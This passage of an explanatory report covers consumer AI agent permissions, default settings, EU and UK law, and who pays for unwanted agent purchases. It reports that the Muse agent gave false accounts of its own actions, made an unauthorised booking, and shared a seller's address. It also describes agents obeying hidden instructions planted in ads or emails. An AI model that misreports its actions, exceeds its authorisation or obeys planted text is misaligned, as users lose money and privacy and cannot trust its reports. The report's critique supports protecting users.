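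Either Meta is right and Aten switched on access without knowing it, or Aten is right and the settings failed to keep Muse out. He couldn't easily find out which, because the agent he asked gave an answer that Meta calls false. Aten argues that a design that surprises people this way is bad even if he did click something, and that criticism holds in either case.

### How permissions pile up

Robb's permission caused trouble within a day, but other permissions may do no harm until long after the user has forgotten them. Wang and colleagues argue that standing permissions build up in this way. Their survey of 21 agent systems is the most systematic evidence so far, though it covers coding, computer-use and workplace tools.

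According to public documents, 14 systems let someone write rules, 15 asked for approval during a task, and 16 let someone set boundaries, such as the folders or websites an agent may use. Some boundaries stay fixed once the agent starts. In the most common arrangement, they can widen while the agent runs but can't narrow, so an "always allow" can't be undone during the run.

The paper is inconsistent about how many systems offer a way to narrow permissions. Its main text lists only OpenClaw and Cursor (a coding tool whose administrators can tighten its policy). An appendix adds Claude Code because its users can edit the settings. The count depends on what qualifies as a way to narrow a permission. A settings file may be enough for a programmer but would be little use to the woman with the family agent.

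Wang and colleagues argue that people rarely shrink boundaries they have expanded, that users of closed systems often relax them and forget they did, and that even closed systems gradually become more open as approvals build up. They give no usage data for these claims and acknowledge that they did no user studies. Their one example is Replit's deleted database, but their account doesn't show that the sandbox there became too broad one approval at a time.

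Their argument is still plausible. A leftover permission, like an open default, never interrupts anyone, and withdrawing it brings no visible benefit that day.

The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of permissions. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of *n* permissions, so three permissions make 3 pairs and ten make 45. Most pairs are harmless, but the user may have granted each permission for a good reason without considering any two together.

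A permission can expand without the user approving anything new. If an update lets an agent use screenshots, an old permission to operate the computer may then cover private chats. Stricter defaults introduced later may not help users who have already granted broader permissions. On 16 November Apple released a test version of its Mac software that separates the accessibility permission from broader control of the device, but IBTimes UK reports that permissions users had already granted stay in effect. Someone who clicked through the setup screens in September therefore keeps the looser settings unless they change them.

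It is hard to say whether household users behave as Wang and colleagues expect. Consumer products document ways to withdraw permissions, although reopened tasks in Claude Cowork kept their permissions. The nearest figure from real use comes from OpenAI, which reports that more than 70% of people with connected health data let ChatGPT use it unprompted. These people had chosen to connect their data, so they were probably more willing than most to allow this. The figure also covers only one permission and doesn't show how many people later changed their minds. Makers could answer the question by publishing, from their own logs, how many users loosen each setting and how many tighten it again.

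### When a stricter default protects less

If many people override a strict default, a milder one may protect more of them. The following figures are invented to show how this works. Suppose a strict default blocks 90% of harmful actions and a milder one 75%. An agent with its protection switched off still blocks 20%, perhaps because the model itself refuses some requests. If 40% of users switch off the strict default and 5% switch off the milder one, the results are:

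Strict: 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 20% = 62%

Milder: 0.95 × 75% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 72%

The strict default blocks 90% of harmful actions if nobody switches it off, and that figure falls by 7 percentage points for every 10% of users who do. It blocks more than the milder default only if fewer than about 25% of users switch it off.

This calculation assumes that all users face the same number of harmful actions, that all harmful actions are equally bad, and that switching off a default removes all of its protection. The first assumption is the least likely to hold. People who switch off a default may be heavy users with many connected accounts, who have more to lose, or careful users who understand the risk and avoid dangerous tasks. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the other invented figures the same. Where the risks differ between users, the 5% who switch off the milder default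 are among the 40% who would switch off the strict one.

| Invented case | Blocked with the strict default | Blocked with the milder default |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone faces the same risk | 62% | 72% |
| Those 40% face twice as many harmful actions as other users | 50% | 71% |
| Those 40% face half as many | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| Same risk, but an override loosens only part of the protection and the agent still blocks 70% | 82% | 75% |

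If the people who switch off the strict default face twice the risk, that default is the better choice only when fewer than about 16% of users switch it off. If they face half the risk, the limit rises to about 39%. A maker that knows how many people switch it off, but not how much risk they face, could therefore choose the wrong default.

The last case reverses the result even though just as many people override the default. With these figures, the strict default does better if the agent still blocks about half or more of all harmful actions after an override. The protection that remains after someone loosens a default may matter more than how strict the default is, which makers often debate.

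OpenAI's 70% is far above the 25% limit, but asking about health data may still have protected some people, because those users loosened one permission and kept the rest, as in the last case. The calculation also leaves out people who give up on a strict product, as Ou recalls some users doing during setup. If they moved to a rival with weaker protection, the strict default would have done worse than these figures suggest.

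### Overrides that give away less

Muse offered Robb a choice between "one time" and "always". Selling a keyboard can take dozens of messages, so approving each one would have defeated the purpose of using an agent. A permission for one task would fit better, covering this listing and ending when the keyboard is sold. Meta's November documentation describes a choice of how long a permission lasts, so Muse may now offer something similar.

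A permission limited to one task would have stopped Muse from using Robb's answer for his next sale, but it wouldn't have kept his address from Usman, who was part of the first sale. The software also needs a clear sign that the task is over, which a sale has but a task like "help me keep up with the school", which could go on for ten years, does not.

Such open-ended tasks need an expiry date. Wang and colleagues suggest that preferences an agent learns from past approvals could fade over time, unlike an "always allow" permission. Expiry does bring more prompts, and if the woman has to renew 12 permissions every month, she will probably renew them all without reading. Letting a permission lapse without a prompt after, say, 60 days of disuse would be less irritating. She would lose little, since she wasn't using it, and forgotten permissions would lapse first. But this would not remove a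 permission that the agent uses every day for the wrong purpose.

A *narrow scope* would have made the biggest difference to Robb. Wang and colleagues propose rule templates that people fill in and ordinary software enforces. For a sale, the template could ask for the item, the lowest acceptable price and whether the agent may agree to a pickup. The software could then block any message containing the address until the seller has approved that buyer. Software can easily check for a known address, but a price can be worded in many ways, so the seller might have to accept offers through a button that the software controls. Adding more fields also makes setup longer, though the maker can reduce this work by filling in cautious answers beforehand.

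Limits on an agent's access have to cover the data as well as the app. In the Signal tests, limiting Muse's official connectors made no difference because notifications and the screen gave it another way to reach the data. Signal responded by blocking screenshots on phones by default, as Antena 3's *Agenții AI pot ajunge la mesajele private* describes. On some devices, Signal shows a pop-up with an option to turn the block off when it detects a screenshot or an AI assistant trying to reach the screen.

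Signal calls its measures incomplete and says it cannot reliably offer the same protection on a Mac. The pop-up tells the user that something is trying to view her chats, but it appears when she wants the agent to finish a task, so she will be tempted to remove the block. If the button removes it permanently, one tap exposes every later chat. A button that allows one screenshot and then restores the block would be safer.

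Ou suggests another way to widen permissions, by letting an agent earn autonomy in a particular context. After 20 correct answers about opening times, for example, the software might offer to let it answer such questions alone. The user would then override the default because of experience with the agent rather than out of annoyance. But 20 honest enquiries are little evidence of how the agent will treat a fraudster, so the new permission should cover only the kind of reply the agent has already got right.

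A *summary of what is now allowed* would help when users have misunderstood or forgotten a permission. Wang and colleagues recommend telling users when their "always allow" choices have together considerably expanded what an agent can do. The summary should state the consequence of each permission. "Muse can send messages on Marketplace" is accurate, but "Muse can give your address to anyone who makes an offer" would have caught Robb's attention. He says Meta has promised to explain the permission more clearly.

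The software should build this summary from its record of permissions, without any input from the model. Muse told Robb that it had never asked for consent, when he had granted a standing permission, and it gave Aten an explanation about notifications that Meta says was false. Because users may not open the summary on their own, the best time to show it is probably when they are about to add another permission, with the existing ones listed beside the new request.

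A *one-step reset* would let a worried user return to the original settings without understanding each one. Muse's reset deletes everything it has stored about the user, which is too much to lose just to withdraw a permission. A better reset would restore the original permissions and keep the memory. It should first list the regular tasks that will stop, such as grocery orders, so that the user doesn't find out later. It would also have to handle permissions controlled by the phone or computer, or at least open the right settings page, because Muse used those permissions in the Signal tests.

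Even a thorough reset affects only future data sharing. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that users cannot take back data an agent has already seen. According to the same story, stopping ChatGPT and a user's dots from sharing memories does not automatically delete what the agent has already received.

*Fixed limits* guarantee some protection whatever settings users override, but only if the limits work. In the invented example, they would raise the 20% that the agent still blocks when somebody switches off everything else. According to Meta's documentation, users must approve every purchase and nobody can disable this requirement. Yet one employee told colleagues that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without authorisation. The employee may have had a version without the limit, or may have approved the booking without realising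 it. It is unclear from the employee's account which happened, but a maker that advertises a fixed limit should be able to find out.

### Is this paternalistic?

Someone who presses "always allow" may know the risk, have little worth stealing and value an agent that doesn't interrupt her. Making her permission expire after two months overrides that choice, and giving her a form with separate boxes for price and address treats her as if she couldn't understand a plain question. The agent's maker doesn't know her circumstances and has its own reasons to limit her, such as avoiding bad publicity. Robb himself still wants an agent, and told the Associated Press that he would consider turning Muse back on.

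The objection depends on the assumption that pressing the button shows what the user wants. Robb pressed "Allow Always", but he thought he was allowing only messages and that there would be a further check before any deal. Holding him to the broadest meaning of the button doesn't respect his choice, because he never chose that. A person who does want to allow everything can still do so when the maker provides clear wording, a narrower option and a list of current permissions. A permanent "always" isn't neutral either, because the maker decided to offer it without an end date. Ou draws on research on nudges to make the general point that defaults are never neutral.

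This reply works less well for expiry and fixed limits, which do constrain people who fully understood. For expiry, a maker can let a user make a permission permanent after she sees in plain words what it covers. She might want that for an agent that reads her calendar. For anything that can empty an account, renewing the permission seems worth the inconvenience.

A fixed limit is easiest to defend when the risk falls on someone other than the user, as it did on Usman and his family. Aten's co-host had no say in whether an agent could read their conversation. Robb suggested labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse". A maker could require such a label, as a fixed limit, on every message the user hasn't reviewed, with almost no inconvenience to someone who wants full automation.

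## Who is responsible for the defaults?

The maker of a consumer agent chooses nearly all of its settings, but the user often gives the final approval before something goes wrong. The main European rules on default settings predate Muse and dots. They cover product security and how much personal data a product uses, but barely cover what an agent may buy, send or delete. Other rules, mainly those for payment cards, cover losses from unwanted orders.

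### Secure by default in the EU

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires makers to supply products "with a secure by default configuration". Users must also be able to reset the product to its original state, a requirement Muse's full reset might already satisfy. A maker and a business customer can agree on other settings for a tailor-made product, but the act has no such exception for consumers.

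Other requirements in the same annex fit agents quite well. Makers must limit the attack surface, turn on automatic security updates where these apply, and record the product's relevant internal activity. They must also protect commands and settings against manipulation the user didn't authorise. The hidden sentence in the shoe advertisement arguably manipulates the agent's commands, so a maker might have to defend against it. However, each requirement applies only "where applicable" and based on the maker's own risk assessment.

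The annex doesn't spell out what a secure configuration contains. For a household agent, it could mean only that strangers can't log in, or also that the agent asks before it sends a bank statement. Under either reading, the act is a poor fit for cases where an agent oversteps with no attacker involved, as Muse did when it accepted an offer for Matt Robb's keyboard.

The annex also limits a product to the data it needs for its intended purpose, but the maker defines that purpose in its instructions and advertising. An agent sold to sort receipts would have no good reason to read medical letters. If the maker sells it as an assistant for the user's whole life, almost any data could seem necessary.

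These duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on sale by then are exempt unless the maker substantially modifies them later, which could matter a great deal for apps that change every few weeks. A company that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Whether the act covers an agent depends on how people get it. The act covers a free app if a company supplies it as part of its business. It also covers processing on the maker's servers if the app needs that processing to do one of its jobs. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on OpenAI's computers, but the ChatGPT app needs it to browse for the user, so the act probably covers both. The act probably doesn't cover an agent that people can use only through a website. A separate directive covers the security of larger cloud companies, but it concerns how they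 manage their own risks.

Free open-source software falls outside the act unless somebody supplies it commercially. That can include selling the program, charging more for support than it costs, using the program to sell other services, or demanding personal data for purposes unrelated to making the software work safely. Sponsorship and regular releases don't by themselves make the supply commercial. The volunteers behind a hobby project would therefore owe the woman with the family agent nothing under this act, while a company that sold the same program under its own name would owe her a secure configuration. People who install such agents themselves may have both the broadest attack surface and the least legal protection.

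The act also lists products that need a stricter assessment, including browsers, password managers and general-purpose assistants for smart homes. An agent for mail and shopping isn't listed, though one built into a browser might be covered. Makers of unlisted products can assess their own products and sign a declaration.

### Data protection by default

Article 25 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), titled *Data protection by design and by default*, applies to the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. By default, a controller may process only the data "necessary for each specific purpose". This limits how much data it collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. The UK has kept the same wording in its own law.

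A maker can't justify a broad default just by letting users narrow it. European guidelines, as summarised on the Romanian data protection authority's site, dataprotection.ro, include settings that users can change in "default settings".

The article applies to whoever controls the data, whether the product is a website or an app. Muse may not comply with it, because it automatically connects some users' Facebook and Instagram accounts. Turning a saved recipe video into a shopping list requires access to saved videos, but not to posts that friends shared with a small group. Meta could reply that the purpose is to provide a personal assistant that knows the user well. A regulator would then have to decide whether that purpose is specific enough.

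By default, a controller must not open personal data to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. An agent that publicly announced its user's holiday without asking would probably break this rule. The rule has little bearing on a single message, such as one giving a home address to one buyer, and pressing "Allow Always" might count as intervention. For purchases, the article covers only the personal data involved.

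The regulation also offers little protection to someone who runs OpenClaw at home. OpenClaw's developers are unlikely to be controllers if they never receive her data, and purely personal use is exempt. If she connects the agent to a company's model, that company has duties regarding the mail its model reads.

Before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave expected Article 25 to have limited influence on how companies build their systems. His *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017) lists weak incentives among Article 25's flaws. A default can breach the rule for years if no regulator examines it.

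### The ban on shared passwords

In 2016 attackers used a program called Mirai to take over large numbers of internet-connected cameras and routers. Mirai tried a short list of factory usernames and passwords, which worked on devices whose owners had never changed them. The attackers then used the devices to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The cameras still worked, so many owners probably never noticed and had little reason to change the password.

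The UK Government later banned this kind of default. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), in force since 29 April 2024, requires each device's password to be unique or set by the user. A maker can't use a series such as "password1" and "password2", or derive passwords from serial numbers without proper encryption. *New product security regime for smart devices*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, gives the maximum fine as £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

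This rule is easier to check than "secure by default", because an inspector can buy two cameras and compare their passwords. But it hardly applies to agents. It covers software that comes with a device or that the device needs for all its intended purposes, so it excludes an optional agent app the woman downloads to her phone. It also exempts desktops, most laptops, and tablets without a mobile connection, the computers where people are likely to install an open-source agent. It doesn't cover an agent on a company's servers either, because that agent isn't part of any device she bought.

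Even if the rule did apply, it would not cover some of the weaknesses found in agents. It bans guessable passwords only when the maker sets them, so OpenClaw could still have let its owners choose a one-letter password. The rule also excludes the keys that programs use to identify themselves to each other, even though agents depend heavily on them.

The UK Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* (2022) lets ministers extend its requirements, without a new law, to any software a person uses with a connected product, whoever made the software. The duty would still fall on the product's manufacturer, importer or distributor. For an agent app on a phone, that would mean the phone's maker rather than the agent's, unless a court treated the app itself as a "product", which the act doesn't define.

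| Law | Agent used only through a website | Company's agent app | Free open-source agent at home | What the law restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably outside | Covered from 11 December 2027 | Outside, unless somebody supplies it commercially | Security and, to a lesser degree, use of data |
| Article 25 | Covered | Covered | Authors probably outside; a company that receives the data is covered | Use and visibility of personal data |
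| UK password rule | Almost certainly outside | Covered only if it comes with the device or the device needs it | Outside on most desktops and laptops | Passwords |

### Steps taken in 2026

The European Commission issued guidance this year explaining which products the Cyber Resilience Act covers and what counts as a substantial modification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands*. The Commission added that frontier AI models with cybersecurity capabilities make prompt compliance more urgent. It seems to mean AI as a threat to other products, not the settings of an agent.

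The act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. Makers must report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours. Unlike the rest of the act, these duties extend to every covered product already on sale, which can include agent apps people use today. If an email tricked thousands of agents into forwarding bank statements, the maker might have to report it, depending partly on whether a model's tendency to obey planted text counts as a flaw in the product. Robb's sale would almost certainly not need reporting, because there was no attack.

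Neither step was aimed at consumer agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners published advice on agents this year, but it is for organisations and isn't binding. None of the three laws has a specific rule on which accounts an agent may connect at sign-up, when it must ask before spending money, or how long an "always allow" permission may last.

### Who pays for an unwanted order?

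Card companies normally refund payments that the cardholder didn't authorise. An agent makes it harder to tell whether she did, because she authorised the agent but perhaps not the purchase.

When OpenAI's first ChatGPT agent, since withdrawn, was still new, a Visa spokesman told the NZ Herald that existing dispute rules apply to agents' purchases. Those rules require proof that the cardholder authorised the payment and received the goods. But storing card details and enrolling in an AI service "may be considered consent for future purchases". Visa still covers purchases that are genuinely unauthorised. Mastercard could not comment before the article appeared, and the newspaper suggested that a test case might be needed to settle the details.

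A user who "stored her card details" may have given them to a shop rather than to an agent. Amanda Williamson, AI director at Deloitte New Zealand, asked Perplexity's agent to order the ingredients for a pavlova and assumed it would check with her before paying. Instead, it tried to complete the order at a supermarket's online store, where she had saved her card, perhaps long before she thought of using an agent. The agent needed no security code, and the purchase failed only because the card had expired.

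Douglas Wood, the lawyer interviewed by CBS News, is more pessimistic. He thinks American federal law gives users no protection if an agent they authorised misreads an instruction or overspends. They can't sue the agent, so they can only cut off its access, by which time the money has gone. He doesn't discuss a claim against the maker, which would depend on the maker's terms of use and how far local consumer law lets those terms limit its liability.

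Suppose the woman has given her agent standing permission to spend up to £80 a week on groceries from one shop. The table applies Visa's statement to four possible orders. No court or card company has ruled on these examples.

| What happens | Why she might have to pay | Why she might get a refund |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders 14 litres of milk instead of 4, within the limit | She gave the permission, and the milk arrived | Only if the shop accepts a return |
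| It orders from a second shop that already has her card | She enrolled in the service and stored the card | The permission named one shop |
| It obeys a hidden instruction and sends gift cards to a stranger | The agent used access she had given it | She neither wanted nor received them |
| A thief gets into her account and orders through the agent | The thief used her agent and her stored card | Visa's protection covers genuinely unauthorised payments |

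The second case matters most for default settings, and Visa's statement doesn't settle it. If card companies treat enrolment as consent to anything the agent buys, her limit of one shop protects her only as long as the software enforces it. If they accept the limit as part of what she authorised, she could use a clear record of her permissions to get her money back.

A default that requires approval for every purchase gives the woman a chance to stop a bad order. But if she misses the mistake and presses "approve", the shop and the maker have good evidence against her, so the default also protects the maker from claims.

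Card rules don't help when an agent sends or reveals something, such as Robb's address. Williamson says liability problems extend beyond card purchases, and asks what happens if an agent books the wrong flight or enters incorrect medical data on a form. She thinks many institutions don't yet understand how powerful agents are, let alone have policies on them.

### Should the maker or the user bear the loss?

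The best argument for making the maker pay is that it knows how its agent fails and can do something about it. In OpenAI's own tests, the withdrawn agent asked for confirmation 91% of the time when it should have, according to the NZ Herald. A user can't predict the other 9% or retrain the model. Non-experts in Yan's experiment also approved at least 40% of the overreach they were asked about, so giving them more decisions wouldn't solve the problem. A large company can spread the cost of refunds across all its users, and having to pay them would give it a reason to choose defaults that lead to fewer refunds.

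OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advised people to give agents the minimum access a task requires. Frith Tweedie, a privacy consultant and former technology lawyer, objected that this leaves users to manage risks that the companies haven't fully addressed.

One argument for making users pay for an agent's mistakes is that many of them want to give it broad access and benefit from doing so. The entrepreneur Chris Franco, who lets agents search his mailbox, compares giving an agent your card details to giving a teenager a credit card without any limits. Few people would expect the card company to cover what the teenager bought. The agent's maker also can't tell a mistaken order from one that the buyer regrets. If it had to refund both, some people would claim refunds for any purchase they regretted, and more careful users would pay higher prices as a result. Volunteers who give away an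 agent could not afford refunds.

But Franco's parent has known the teenager for years and chose to hand over the card. A new user doesn't know how an agent will behave and may not have chosen its access. So the argument for user responsibility is strong only when the maker set narrow defaults and explained plainly what wider settings would allow.

It would probably be fairest to divide the losses according to what the user permitted. If the woman knowingly allowed £80 of groceries a week, she should pay for groceries within that limit, including the unwanted milk, unless the agent ignored a clear instruction about the amount. The maker should pay if the agent goes to another shop, exceeds the limit or obeys a stranger, or if the wording of the permission misled her. This would make vague permissions expensive for the company that writes them. It would also require a reliable record of what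 she allowed, kept by someone other than the company that might have to pay. It wouldn't work for an agent with no company behind it, because the owner would still bear most of the losses.

### A duty of loyalty

An agent can stay within its permissions and still serve somebody else's interests. If the woman asks for children's shoes under £40, it might choose a £39 pair because the seller pays the agent's maker a commission, even though a £25 pair would have suited her better. The purchase is secure and authorised, and she may never learn that she overpaid.

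A *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to put another person's interests first, as a trustee must for a beneficiary, could cover default settings. In their Loyal Agents project, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports and Stanford researchers are studying which fiduciary and other duties agents should owe their users. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* describes the project's second workshop, which included people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Visa. The organisers want standards in place before harmful practices become established.

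One group there worked on "authorization primitives", a common language for what an agent may do on someone's behalf. Existing login standards rely on software behaving predictably, but agents don't. A shared format could let a shop's computer read the limit of £80 and refuse any larger order from the agent. Other groups planned ways to test whether an agent follows its user's preferences and whether people can trust it. These are research plans and don't yet bind any company.

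The duty would have to fall on the maker, since nobody can sue a program. Sandra Matz, who studies psychology and computer science at Columbia Business School, told CBS News that guilt and shame help stop a human assistant from betraying a confidence, and that an agent has no such feelings. With an agent, that protection would have to come from the threat of a lawsuit against the company.

Loyalty also needs limits. An agent devoted entirely to Robb might have told his buyer that three other people wanted the keyboard. In a family, the same agent may serve a mother and a teenager who want different things. A breach would also be hard to prove from a single purchase, because the £39 shoes might really have been better. A regulator would have to compare thousands of recommendations with the commissions behind them, and only the maker could supply that data.

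### What makers gain from more access

Makers have good commercial reasons to connect their agents to more accounts. An agent that can read a user's mail, calendar and shopping history can do more for her than one limited to a single folder, and she will find it harder to switch to a rival that has none of her data. If the maker earns money from sales or advertising, her data may be valuable too. Consumer Reports warns that agents could become "sophisticated sales funnels". Even Altman's product becomes more useful as a user connects more accounts, which conflicts with his advice about minimum access.

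But the fear of losing users' trust gives companies a reason to make defaults safer. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News that he would love an agent to handle his mail and bills but won't connect his accounts to any agent on sale, because he thinks the companies released them without enough security. Better protection might win customers like him. Public complaints can also bring changes, as when Meta reportedly promised Robb a clearer explanation of the permission he had granted.

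It is unclear how strong this pressure is. Many people tried Muse despite doubts like Kovetz's, and it quickly became the most downloaded product in Apple's App Store. Fines might add to the pressure, but in some countries they are tiny. Tweedie told the NZ Herald that New Zealand's maximum privacy fine of NZ$10,000 is no deterrent to global AI companies.

Companies also lose trust only over the failures that people notice. Robb complained because a stranger had come to his building. If an agent sent a bank statement to a fraudster while summarising the week's mail, its user would see no reason to complain until money went missing, and even then she might blame her bank.
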